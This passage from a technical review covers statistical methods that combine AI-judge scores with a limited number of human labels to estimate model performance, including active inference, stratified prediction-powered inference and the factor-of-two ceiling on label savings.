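| Age coefficient for income | 50 | 20 |
| Odds ratio for proteins | 31 to 33 | 25 |

For Biden's approval, correcting the average with the predictions reduces the number of labels needed from 100 to about 20, a factor of about 5. Choosing which people to ask reduces it further to about 15, a factor of about 1.3.

The census result looks like an exception because its sampling rule also accounts for each person's influence on the estimate. Some people influence a regression coefficient far more than others, and the best rule multiplies the expected error by that influence. Every item has the same influence on a simple average, so a team estimating a model's average score can't obtain this part of the gain. The two approval rates are a better guide to what the team might expect.

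None of the predictors in these experiments was an AI judge scoring a model's outputs. In the surveys, XGBoost was trained on half of the dataset, with true labels of the same kind it would later predict, and the savings were calculated without counting those labels. An evaluation team usually has far fewer human labels, and its judge's confidence may be a poor guide to where the judge errs.

Zrnic and Candès also tried a poor predictor, an XGBoost model trained on only 10 Pew responses. They ran the sequential version, which retrained the model after every 100 new responses. For Biden, it needed about 40% fewer labels than active inference without retraining and about 30% fewer than PPI. For Trump, it needed about 45% and 35% fewer. These figures imply that active inference without retraining needed roughly a sixth more labels than PPI, so choosing items by the untrained model's uncertainty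 was worse than choosing them at random. The comparison with PPI also overstates what selection gained in the sequential version, because PPI kept using the model trained on 10 responses while the sequential version had a better one.

### Using a language model's stated confidence

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) tested a setting closer to model evaluation in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* They used GPT-4o to label texts for social-science research and adapted active inference to choose which texts people should also label, a method they call confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o had no training on the task and had the same role as an AI judge, except that the texts it labeled were written by people rather than by another model.

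There were three collections of text:

- 5,480 requests posted on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, which people had marked as polite or impolite. The targets were two regression coefficients, which relate politeness to hedging and to words such as "we".
- 2,300 news headlines about global warming, labeled by whether they agreed that it is a serious concern. The target was an odds ratio that relates agreement to words such as "expert" and "proven".
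- 2,000 news articles, labeled as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The targets were the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.57.

To get the confidence scores, Gligorić and colleagues first asked the model to label a text. In a separate prompt, they gave it that label and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the label applied to the text. They preferred this to using the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, because training on human feedback tends to make those overconfident. In all three collections, texts with higher stated confidence had more accurate labels.

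As human labels came in, they trained XGBoost to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, rather than putting that confidence directly into the sampling rule. They set each text's chance of a human label in proportion to the square root of the prediction, which matches the best rule. For the two politeness coefficients, they also multiplied by each text's influence on the coefficient. They then added the weight λ from PPI++, so that the estimate relies less on GPT-4o where its labels are poor.

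The main comparison used 500 human labels and 100 repetitions. The table converts the reported gains into label-savings factors relative to using human labels alone. The alternative method used GPT-4o's labels with uniform sampling and λ fixed at 1, as in plain PPI.

| Target | Uniform sampling, λ = 1 | Confidence-driven inference |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and hedging | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| Politeness and "we" words | 0.92 | 4.19 |
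| Agreement and "expert" words | 1.14 | 2.03 |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 1.61 | 1.64 |

Gligorić and colleagues report that, over a range of budgets, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels used alone. In the main comparison, the 90% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 97% of the time. For the headlines, where GPT-4o agreed with humans most, intervals based only on its labels contained the true value 0% of the time, and the estimated odds ratio was in the wrong direction.

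The two shares are the quantities most like a model's average score, and the advantage over uniform sampling was small for both. The factor rose by about 8% for left-leaning articles and 2% for right-leaning ones. With GPT-3.5, a weaker annotator, it rose by 13% and 11%. The factor above 4 was for a regression coefficient, where the sampling rule could also favor the most influential texts.

Even these differences can't all be attributed to selection. The uniform method kept λ at 1, which made it perform worse than human labels alone for both politeness coefficients. The missing comparison is PPI++ with uniform sampling, which would use the same λ and differ only in which texts people label.

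In a robustness check, Gligorić and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to GPT-4o's confidence scores for the headlines, until its confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong labels. With 500 human labels, the gain over human labels alone was 43% with the original scores and 41% with the noisiest ones. They attribute this to the weight λ, which keeps GPT-4o's labels useful even when its confidence carries no information. If so, most of the gain did not depend on knowing which headlines GPT-4o was unsure about. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the main results show a gain of 103% for the same target, budget and model.

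The weight λ also protects against less than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Gligorić and colleagues promise conclusions no less accurate than those from human labels alone. For any given set of sampling probabilities, a well-chosen λ ensures that adding GPT-4o's labels cannot make the estimate less accurate in large samples. But they acknowledge in their discussion that misleading confidence scores can produce such poor probabilities that the estimate is less accurate than one from uniformly sampled human labels. λ cannot correct this because the team computes it after people have labeled the poorly chosen texts.

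## Grouping items by judge score and correcting within each group, 2024

Active inference sets a separate chance of a human label for each item, so it needs a usable confidence score for every item. In June 2024, Fisch and colleagues introduced a coarser design, stratified prediction-powered inference (StratPPI). An evaluation team sorts outputs into strata by judge score, has humans label a fixed number from each stratum, and applies the PPI++ correction separately within each one. The paper, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models*, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

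A judge is seldom equally reliable on everything. It may check an answer about the capital of France accurately but do poorly on advice about cooking a hamburger. PPI++ gives the judge the same weight λ in both cases, which may be too low for the first and too high for the second.

### The estimate

A team using StratPPI proceeds as follows.

1. The judge scores every output.
2. The team divides the outputs into strata. If the judge gives only a few different scores, each score gets its own stratum. Otherwise the team ranks the outputs by score and cuts the ranking into equal-sized groups.
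3. Before seeing any human labels, the team decides how many to buy in each stratum, and draws that many outputs at random.
4. It computes a PPI++ estimate within each stratum.
5. It multiplies each estimate by the stratum's share of the pool and adds the results.

Let w be a stratum's share of the pool, n_k its number of human labels and N_k its number of outputs with only a judge score. The estimate is the sum over all strata of

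w × [average of Y over the n_k + λ_k·(average of f over the N_k − average of f over the n_k)].

The best weight has the same form as in PPI++, but uses only data from the stratum:

λ_k = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n_k/N_k)·Var(f)).

A team can therefore rely on the judge where its scores follow the human labels and ignore it elsewhere. The variance of the estimate is the sum over strata of

w² × [λ_k²·Var(f)/N_k + Var(Y − λ_k·f)/n_k],

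and the interval follows from it as before.

The correction does nothing if the judge only passes or flags answers and each verdict has its own stratum. All scores in a stratum are then identical, so the two averages of f cancel, leaving the stratified human mean. In the running example, StratPPI therefore gives the same margins already calculated for that mean. The correction can help only when scores vary within a stratum, for instance when the judge gives probabilities.

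### When grouping improves on PPI++

Fisch and colleagues prove that under proportional allocation, with the same λ in every stratum, StratPPI's variance in large samples is never higher than that of PPI++. The proof splits the variance of Y − λf into the average variance within strata and the variance of the strata's averages. Both contribute to the variance of PPI++, but proportional allocation removes the second, as it did in the running example. Choosing the best λ for each stratum can only reduce the variance further.

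According to their result, the two methods tie if the average human label and the average judge score are each the same in all strata. Strata cut by judge score never meet this condition because their average scores differ by construction, but the gain can still be close to zero. With a nearly unlimited supply of judge scores, the proof shows that a tie requires only that Y − λf has the same average in every stratum. This holds when the average human label rises linearly with the judge's score, with slope λ, a relationship that PPI++ already fully uses. For the same reason, PPI++ and proportional stratification reached the same 2.2-point margin in the running example, where the judge has only two possible scores and a straight line always fits two points.

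Grouping helps most when the relationship between the judge's scores and human ratings is not a straight line. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge trained to predict star ratings when people mostly give one star or five. Because it is trained to keep its errors small, the judge avoids extreme scores. The human rating might then be about one star above the judge's score when that score is over 2.5, and about one star below it otherwise. A separate correction for each group removes both errors.

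### Dividing the labels among the groups

The variance is lowest when each stratum's number of labels is proportional to

w × the standard deviation of Y − λ_k·f in that stratum.

The method uses Neyman allocation, which assigns more labels to strata that are larger or more variable. Here, variability means how much the difference between the human label and the judge's prediction varies within a stratum. A large stratum where human labels vary a lot from one answer to the next may therefore need few labels if the judge predicts that variation well.

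This standard deviation is unknown before labeling, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible human label. They calculate how much Y − λf would vary across the stratum if those probabilities were correct. For yes/no labels, with the judge's probability p as its score and λ set to 1, the estimated variance is the average of p(1 − p). The shortcut formula in the paper's appendix also adds the variance of p within the stratum, which is correct when λ is 0 but not when λ is 1. The added term is small if the strata are narrow.

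The interval remains valid in large samples even if the judge's confidence is wrong, because the proof of coverage allows any division of the labels that gives every stratum a fixed, positive share. The confidence affects only that division, while the variance in the interval comes from the labels. An overconfident judge can still waste much of the budget. In the version of the running example where 5% of the passed answers are wrong, suppose the judge gives each flagged answer a probability of 0.5.

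| Basis for the allocation | Labels on passed answers | Labels on flagged answers | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum size only | 320 | 80 | 2.9 |
| Accurate confidence (0.95 on passed answers) | 254 | 146 | 2.7 |
| Overconfidence (0.999 on passed answers) | 81 | 319 | 4.0 |

Uniform sampling without the judge gives 3.4 points, so the overconfident allocation is worse than using no judge. Accurate confidence improves on proportional allocation by only 0.2 points.

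### Simulations and real data

The first experiments in the StratPPI paper used simulated human scores with variance 1, divided into two equal strata. The judge's score was the human score plus a bias and random noise. When both strata had the same bias and noise, StratPPI performed about as well as PPI++. When the biases differed, PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, while StratPPI gave much narrower intervals. When the noise differed, StratPPI again did better than PPI++, and using the best allocation instead of the proportional one improved the results further.

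The formulas above reproduce this pattern. The table gives label-savings factors for three examples of these settings, assuming unlimited judge scores.

| Bias in the two strata | Standard deviation of the noise | PPI++ | StratPPI, proportional | StratPPI, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| +2 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

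In the second row, the judge's scores track human scores closely within each stratum, but the judge's bias differs between the two strata, which obscures this in the pooled data. In the third row, the best allocation assigns about 90% of the labels to the noisy stratum.

Fisch and colleagues then tried three real datasets, in each case estimating a share of yes answers:

- Seahorse, a collection of summaries in several languages. The target was the share of one system's summaries that the source document fully supports, and the judge was a version of the language model mT5 trained for this task. The experiment used 2,727 summaries from that system.
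- AttributedQA, in which a system answers a question and cites a document. An answer counts as correct only if the document supports it. The judge was a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. There were 1,000 human labels and 3,000 judge scores.
- Galaxy, with 16,743 telescope images. The target was the share of spiral galaxies, and an image classifier took the place of the judge.

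The experiments used ten equal-sized strata and repeated the sampling 1,000 times at each budget. The table shows roughly how much narrower the 95% intervals were than those from human labels alone, at the budgets where StratPPI improved most on PPI++. The last two columns convert these reductions into label-savings factors.

| Dataset | Reduction, PPI++ | Reduction, StratPPI | Factor, PPI++ | Factor, StratPPI |
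|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Galaxy | 25% | 35% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

On Galaxy, allocating labels by confidence accounted for about ten points, nearly all of the advantage over PPI++. On the two language datasets it contributed less, so more of the gain came from grouping.

Fisch and colleagues also report that on Seahorse, StratPPI with 300 labels was about as precise as 600 human labels used alone. This doesn't fit the 20% reduction in interval width, which would make 300 labels equivalent to about 470. Matching 600 would take a 29% reduction. The figure of 470 seems more likely, because Hofer and colleagues obtained similar savings on the same task.

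The judges in these language experiments were models trained for the specific task. An appendix to the StratPPI paper covers the more common case of a general-purpose model following a prompt. Gemini Ultra compared answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, and the average of ten verdicts served as both its score and its confidence. Grouping still helped, but the confidence was poorly calibrated, and using it to allocate labels became less effective as the number of labels grew. The averaging may have contributed to this, because when all ten verdicts agree, the estimated variance for that item is zero, however often humans disagree with the judge on such items.

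### Grouping and correction overlap

StratPPI groups the items, divides the human labels unequally among the groups and corrects with the judge's scores. The main experiments compare it with PPI++ and with uniformly sampled human labels, but not with a stratified mean of the human labels, so they can't show how much the correction adds once the items are grouped.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, studied these choices separately for image classifiers. In their main experiments, they estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a large set of classification tasks. Instead of a judge score, they used a predicted probability that CLIP had classified an image correctly, based on either CLIP's own confidence or a larger version of the model. They divided the images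 into ten strata by this probability.

With proportional allocation and no correction, stratification never did worse than uniform sampling. The label-savings factor was about 10 on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on photographs of cars, but there was no gain on Dmlab Frames, a set of images from a simulated environment. On Dmlab Frames, the predicted probabilities were much the same for images that CLIP classified correctly and incorrectly, so the strata did little to separate the two. Using the larger model's predictions increased the savings.

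Adding the correction to a stratified sample made almost no difference. Scores within a narrow stratum are nearly the same, so subtracting them from the human labels barely changes the variance. Fogliato and colleagues also show that when the predicted probabilities are accurate, correcting a uniform sample removes about as much variance as stratifying by those probabilities. Both methods remove the variation that the scores can predict, so using them together adds little. Liu and colleagues later found the same overlap with AI judges. After they grouped items into ten strata, even the best linear correction lowered the mean-squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%.

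Neyman allocation was riskier, and on some tasks it did worse than uniform sampling. Fogliato and colleagues estimated each stratum's standard deviation from the predicted probabilities, much as StratPPI does. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects, this assigned too few labels to the stratum with the highest predictions, where CLIP still made many errors. Calibrating the larger model's predictions fixed the problem, and Neyman allocation then matched or beat uniform sampling on every task. But the calibration used true labels for half of each dataset, which a team with a few hundred labels doesn't have. Proportional allocation needs no calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the items.

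For this reason, they recommend proportional allocation by default and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated. They also prove that, under proportional allocation, the best strata minimize the squared differences in expected accuracy within each stratum. The standard clustering algorithm k-means searches for such strata, which can differ in size, unlike the equal-sized strata that StratPPI uses.

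### Grouping labels that a team already has

StratPPI requires the team to choose the number of labels in each stratum beforehand. Hofer and colleagues, the same group that developed StratPPI, instead drew the labeled items at random from the whole pool and sorted them into strata afterwards. This also works for labels collected before anyone planned to group the items. However, the team can't assign extra labels to a difficult stratum, and a stratum may end up with very few labels by chance.

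This version is Bayesian. It assigns a probability distribution to each group's average judge score, average correction and share of the pool, to show how uncertain each one is given the data. A computer draws a value for each quantity from these distributions, combines the values into one estimate and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. For an ordinary PPI estimate, this method gives nearly the same interval as the usual formula, so the difference in performance comes from the grouping rather than from the Bayesian calculation.

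The paper proposes a simpler estimate for yes/no judges. It multiplies the human acceptance rate among answers the judge passed by the share of answers it passed, then adds the same product for flagged answers. This is again a stratified mean of human labels, with the items grouped after sampling. It extends easily to a judge that sometimes answers "unknown", since those items form a third group.

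The table converts their interval widths at 300 human labels into label-savings factors. The last column uses five equal-sized strata, each with its own λ.

| Task | Plain PPI | PPI++ | Five strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse, support by the source | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Seahorse, main ideas of the source | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AttributedQA, first system | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| AttributedQA, second system | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

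Grouping raised the factor by 3% to 31% compared with PPI++. The factors may all be slightly too high, because the human-only baseline used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

The result reversed with fewer than about 100 to 150 labels. Five strata with λ fixed at 1 then gave wider intervals than plain PPI, because each stratum had only 20 or 30 labels to estimate its correction with. Hofer and colleagues also tried choosing the strata with a regression tree, which splits the items at the cuts that best separate high from low human labels. Coverage stayed above 95% when the number of strata was fixed at five. When they also used the same labels to search for the best number of strata, coverage fell to between 86% and 92%. Setting the strata by judge score before looking at any human labels avoids this problem.

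Software for evaluation teams now includes the stratified correction. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of Stratified PPI++ for Mean Estimation* describes simulations of one such Python library, with four strata, 500 labels and proportional allocation. Coverage was close to the nominal level for both weak and strong judges. But each stratum had at least 100 labels, so the simulations don't test the small strata that Hofer and colleagues had problems with.

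### Fixed numbers or a random draw for each item

StratPPI and active inference use the judge's confidence for the same purpose, but StratPPI fixes the number of labels in each stratum, so a team that plans 400 labels collects exactly 400. Under active inference, the number varies around the budget.

Fixing the number of labels in each group also makes the estimate less sensitive to a consistent bias in the judge, a bias that increases the variance of active inference. If all 400 labels in the original running example go to flagged answers, the stratified estimate has a margin of 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 points for active inference with the same expected number of labels. The difference disappears if the judge gives the flagged answers a probability of 0.5 instead of 0, because its scores are then correct on average.

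Drawing each item separately allows finer targeting than stratifying, which gives all items in a stratum the same chance of a human label, even if the judge is sure about some and unsure about others. Fogliato and colleagues left out designs with a separate chance for each item because, with many strata, such designs improve little on Neyman allocation. That holds as long as the strata reflect whatever predicts the judge's errors. If the errors depend on the type of question as well as the score, a team would have to group by both, which StratPPI allows. But the number of strata grows quickly. Ten score groups for each of four question types make 40 strata, so a budget of 400 labels allows an average of ten per stratum.

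## Whether targeted labeling can beat the factor-of-two ceiling

Dorner and colleagues released their proof of the factor-of-two limit in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The limit matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge. But the proof assumes uniform sampling, while active inference and Neyman allocation both sample non-uniformly.

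### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers evaluations in which the human and the judge each give a yes or a no. Write b for the evaluated model's true score (θ in the first section) and a for the judge's agreement, the share of answers on which its verdict matches the human label. The team has n answers with both a verdict and a human label, each drawn independently at random, and N more answers with a verdict only. The result is:

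If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, no unbiased estimate of b has a label-savings factor above 2.

This holds however many verdicts the team collects.

The condition concerns the judge's agreement with the truth, which can differ from its accuracy on the task. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and passes the model's answers that match its own. With two options per question, its agreement equals its accuracy. With four options, its agreement can be higher, because when the judge and the model choose different wrong answers, the judge still correctly marks the model's answer as wrong. A judge slightly less accurate than the model can therefore fall outside the theorem.

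Dorner and colleagues' abstract makes the claim for every debiasing method and doesn't mention sampling. The formal statement in the ICLR version also omits the sampling assumption, but another version specifies independent, identically distributed draws, and the proof depends on them.

### Why a weaker judge saves so little

The proof first shows that the factor is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. It then shows that ρ² is at most one half.

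The limit on the factor comes from the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. Each labeled answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the judge passed or flagged it and whether the human accepted or rejected it. Three unknowns determine the probability of each group: the judge's sensitivity q₁, its specificity q₀, and b. Dorner and colleagues calculated the minimum variance from these probabilities and found that it equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ. If a team labels flagged answers at a higher rate than passed ones, the probabilities change and the calculation no longer applies. The calculation also doesn't cover estimators that use the content of the questions as well as the scores.

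The limit on ρ² takes four steps.

1. Fix b and a. Because a = b·q₁ + (1 − b)·q₀, the specificity q₀ determines the sensitivity q₁, so only q₀ is left to vary.
2. As q₀ varies from 0 to 1, ρ² is highest at one of the two ends.
3. At q₀ = 0, the judge passes every wrong answer, and ρ² is at most 1/9.
4. At q₀ = 1, the judge flags every wrong answer. ρ² then rises with a, which can't exceed b. At a = b, it equals (2b − 1)/(2b), which is always below one half.

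Putting the value from step 4 into 1/(1 − ρ²) gives 2b. The ceiling is therefore 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 1.2 for one that is right 60%.

The running example reaches this ceiling, because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model and flags every wrong answer. (The theorem requires q₀ to be below 1, so the example is a limiting case.)

The savings are much smaller when the judge shares the model's mistakes. Suppose that on two-option questions the model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. Every wrong answer from the model then matches the judge's answer, so the judge marks it correct. The savings factor is at most 1.125 in this case, and about 1.01 for a model with 90% accuracy and a judge with 80%. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that better classifiers mostly improve on weaker ones this way, by correcting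 some of their errors without adding new ones.

A more accurate judge can save more labels. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so it is 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes. The theorem also applies to other cheap raters. For example, the factor-of-two limit holds for a majority vote of crowd workers if the vote is less accurate than the evaluated model.

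### Judges that give probabilities

A probability can give the team more information than a pass or a flag. For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues proved a weaker result that covers PPI++ but not every unbiased estimator.

Let r be the share of answers with a given judge score that humans accept. If the judge is calibrated, r is simply the judge's stated probability. The result replaces agreement with soft agreement, which credits the judge with r when a human accepts the answer and 1 − r when a human rejects it. Since humans accept a share r of these answers, the average credit is

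E[r² + (1 − r)²] = 1 − 2·E[r(1 − r)],

where E means the average over all answers. If soft agreement is at most b, then

E[r(1 − r)] ≥ (1 − b)/2.

The left side is the variance that remains in a human label once the judge's score is known, and PPI++ can't reduce the variance per label below it. A human label used without the judge has variance b(1 − b), so the factor is again at most 2b.

This condition also covers some judges whose agreement with humans is higher than the model's accuracy. Suppose the model gets 90% of 10,000 answers right. The judge passes 9,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and flags 1,000, of which 400 are correct. The judge agrees with humans on 92% of the answers, but its soft agreement is about 88%, and the factor is only 1.4.

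### Tests on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues compared their limit with data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The judge answered the questions itself and marked answers correct if they matched its own. For each pair of judge and evaluated model, they calculated 1/(1 − ρ²), the best possible factor with unlimited judge verdicts. They didn't simulate a team with few labels.

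The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below 2, and it stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers to the same prompts, GPT-4 was the judge and the majority vote of experts was the human label. The factor came close to 2 for some of the six evaluated models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

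With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using its probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the factor for all the evaluated models. The factor remained below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are slightly weaker. It rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

These tests suit the theorem because judging an MMLU answer in this way is as hard as answering the question. Dorner and colleagues note that the factor can exceed 2, even for leading models, when answers are much easier to check than to produce or when there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge.

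They also report that earlier studies rarely raised effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. Fisch and colleagues claim a doubling on Seahorse, which would put StratPPI exactly at a factor of 2, but that claim is doubtful.

Dorner and colleagues suggest looking at balanced agreement B, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because a high agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee any saving. They prove that ρ² is at least 4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² and at most |2B − 1|. In their experiments, the savings were much closer to the lower limit. The factor 4b(1 − b) makes that limit small for a very accurate model, even with a good judge.

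### What the paper reports about stratified sampling

Dorner and colleagues state that their results concern uniform sampling. They suggest that StratPPI might do somewhat better, for instance because a judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some strata, but that the limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies within each stratum, where sampling is uniform.

An appendix tests this idea on MMLU, treating the 57 subjects as strata and calculating the best factor that a judge-based correction could achieve for each one.

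| Judge | Evaluated model | Subjects with a factor above 2, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 1 |

When GPT-4 judged the two stronger models, the factor was higher in most subjects than for MMLU as a whole, but it never exceeded 2. The paper concludes that, for leading models, StratPPI rarely improves on standard stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

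That comparison leaves out the gain from stratification itself, because its baseline is already a stratified sample of human labels. It measures only what the judge's correction adds within each stratum. In the running example, with the judge's two verdicts as strata, the correction adds nothing, yet labeling only flagged answers gives an overall factor of 9. The MMLU strata were also subjects rather than judge scores, and the calculation didn't cover moving labels between strata.

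Stratifying by judge score with proportional allocation can't beat the factor-of-two ceiling if soft agreement is at most b. With very narrow strata, the variance of the stratified human mean is E[r(1 − r)]/n, which the calculation for graded scores already covers, and wider strata can only increase it. On AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues found that uniform sampling had up to 2.96 times the mean-squared error of a proportional stratified mean. A factor this high is possible only if the judge's soft agreement exceeds the evaluated system's score, so the result is consistent with the theorem. When soft agreement is at most b, exceeding a factor of 2 requires unequal allocation.

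### The limit under ideal targeting

Combining Dorner and colleagues' condition for graded scores with Neyman allocation can also give a limit for unequal allocation. The following derivation is not in their paper, and it assumes unlimited judge scores and a team that knows r for every score.

Divide the answers into strata so narrow that every answer in a stratum has the same score. Correcting with the score then adds nothing, and the standard deviation of the human labels in a stratum is √(r(1 − r)). Neyman allocation gives the overall estimate a variance of

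(E√(r(1 − r)))²/n.

This is the lowest variance that choosing items by their judge score can achieve. Reaching it requires sampling in proportion to √(r(1 − r)), the same square-root rule as in active inference. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives such a rule for a wider class of estimates and for labeling in several rounds. Both derivations leave out the constraint that an item's sampling probability cannot exceed 1, which matters only if the budget is large enough to label every answer in the most uncertain group.

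The square root √(r(1 − r)) is never more than one half. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by the same square root shows that r(1 − r) is at most half of √(r(1 − r)). Averaging over all answers and applying the condition on soft agreement gives

E√(r(1 − r)) ≥ 2·E[r(1 − r)] ≥ 1 − b.

The variance is therefore at least (1 − b)²/n. Dividing b(1 − b)/n, the variance of uniformly sampled human labels, by this minimum gives a label-savings factor of at most

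b/(1 − b).

The limit also applies to every yes/no judge with agreement between 0.5 and b, because such a judge's soft agreement can't exceed b either, as Dorner and colleagues prove.

| Model's true score b | Highest factor, uniform sampling | Highest factor, ideal targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 19.0 |

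If the model's score is below two-thirds, a judge that meets the condition can't save more than half the labels, however well the team targets them. Above two-thirds, targeting can in principle beat the ceiling, and the possible gain grows quickly as the model improves.

A judge reaches this limit only if its soft agreement equals b and, for every score it gives, r is either 0 or 1 (complete certainty) or one half (an even chance). The running example has this form, with r equal to 1 for passed answers and one half for flagged ones, so its factor reaches 9.

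Most judges don't separate the answers so neatly. For the judge with 92% agreement, which passes 400 wrong answers and flags 400 correct ones, ideal targeting raises the factor only from 1.4 to 1.6. For the judge that shares the model's mistakes, with accuracies of 80% and 90%, the factor rises from 1.01 to 1.13. Its mistakes are spread among 9,000 passed answers, and every answer it flags is correct, so there is no small group to concentrate the labels on.

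### A few undetected mistakes remove most of the gain

The factor of 9 depends on all 8,000 passed answers being correct. The table shows what happens if some are wrong while half of the flagged answers remain correct. In every row, the judge's agreement equals the model's score, so the theorem's condition holds. The last column gives results for a team that sends 81 of its 400 labels to passed answers, which would be the best choice if 0.1% of those answers were wrong.

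| Wrong answers among the 8,000 passed | Factor, uniform sampling with PPI++ | Factor, best targeting | Labels on passed answers under best targeting | Factor if the team assumes 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 8 (0.1%) | 1.8 | 5.8 | 81 | 5.8 |
| 80 (1%) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 177 | 2.2 |
| 160 (2%) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 211 | 1.4 |
| 400 (5%) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 254 | 0.7 |

The best possible factor falls to 3.0 when 1% of the passed answers are wrong and below 2 at about 2.8%. It falls this quickly because the best allocation follows the square root of r(1 − r), which rises steeply as r moves away from 1. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the passed answers need a fifth of the labels because there are so many of them.

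A team that underestimates the error rate does even worse. If it assumes 0.1% and the true rate is 2%, its factor is 1.4, slightly less than with uniform sampling and PPI++. If the true rate is 5%, the factor is 0.7, so the team would need fewer labels by ignoring the judge and sampling uniformly.

Checking the assumption uses much of the budget. To rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the team would have to spend three-quarters of its 400 labels on about 300 randomly chosen passed answers and find no mistakes. Ruling out 0.1% would take about 2,500 labels. The team could use labels from earlier evaluations instead, but Fiedler found that a judge's error rates may not carry over to a new model.

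### What the team has to know about the judge's errors

Targeted labeling can therefore exceed the theorem's ceiling for uniform sampling, but only if the judge is almost always right on a large, identifiable group of answers. To check this, the team needs to know how often the judge is wrong at each score, especially where it seems most reliable, and not just its average accuracy.

The difficulty also arises outside model evaluation. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) studies essays scored by GPT-4o mini and by people. The ideal strata would group essays by how much the human score varies around the model's prediction, but nobody can observe that until people have scored the essays. The strata therefore have to be based on the predictions and on features computed from the text.

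When the judge's reliability differs only moderately between groups of items, sampling the groups at different rates saves few additional human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups, one where the judge's scores explain 60% of the variation in human scores and one where they explain 30%. Sampling these groups at different rates saves just over 2% of the human labels. If the judge's scores instead explain 90% and 10% of the variation, Neyman's formula gives a saving of 20% for two equally large groups with equally variable human scores, which increases the label-savings factor by only a quarter.

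Uncertainty-based sampling is risky when the uncertainty scores are only roughly right. In a simulation estimating an odds ratio, *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* found that the best mixture of uncertainty-based and uniform sampling gave the uncertainty-based rule a median weight of only 0.25. Li and colleagues instead designed a sampling rule that aims to be no worse than either uniform sampling or the team's original rule. This reduces the risk of doing worse than uniform sampling, but it can't supply missing information about where the judge errs.

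*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) analyzes how far human labeling can be reduced when rankings are based on comparisons between pairs of models. The chance of asking a human about a pair can shrink to zero without invalidating the inference only if the judge is perfect. Otherwise, human sampling has to continue, although a good judge allows a lower minimum rate for the same precision. This is consistent with the running example, in which the passed answers can go unlabeled only if the judge makes no mistakes on them.

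Wu and colleagues analyze a more favorable form of targeting, in which the chance of labeling an item is proportional to the actual size of its prediction error. This can't serve as a practical limit for yes/no labels, because knowing the size of the error would usually reveal the label. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to yes, the error is 0.2 when the human says yes and 0.8 when the human says no. Under this assumption, their own method has a lower variance than active inference when the budget is small and most of the errors are in the same direction.

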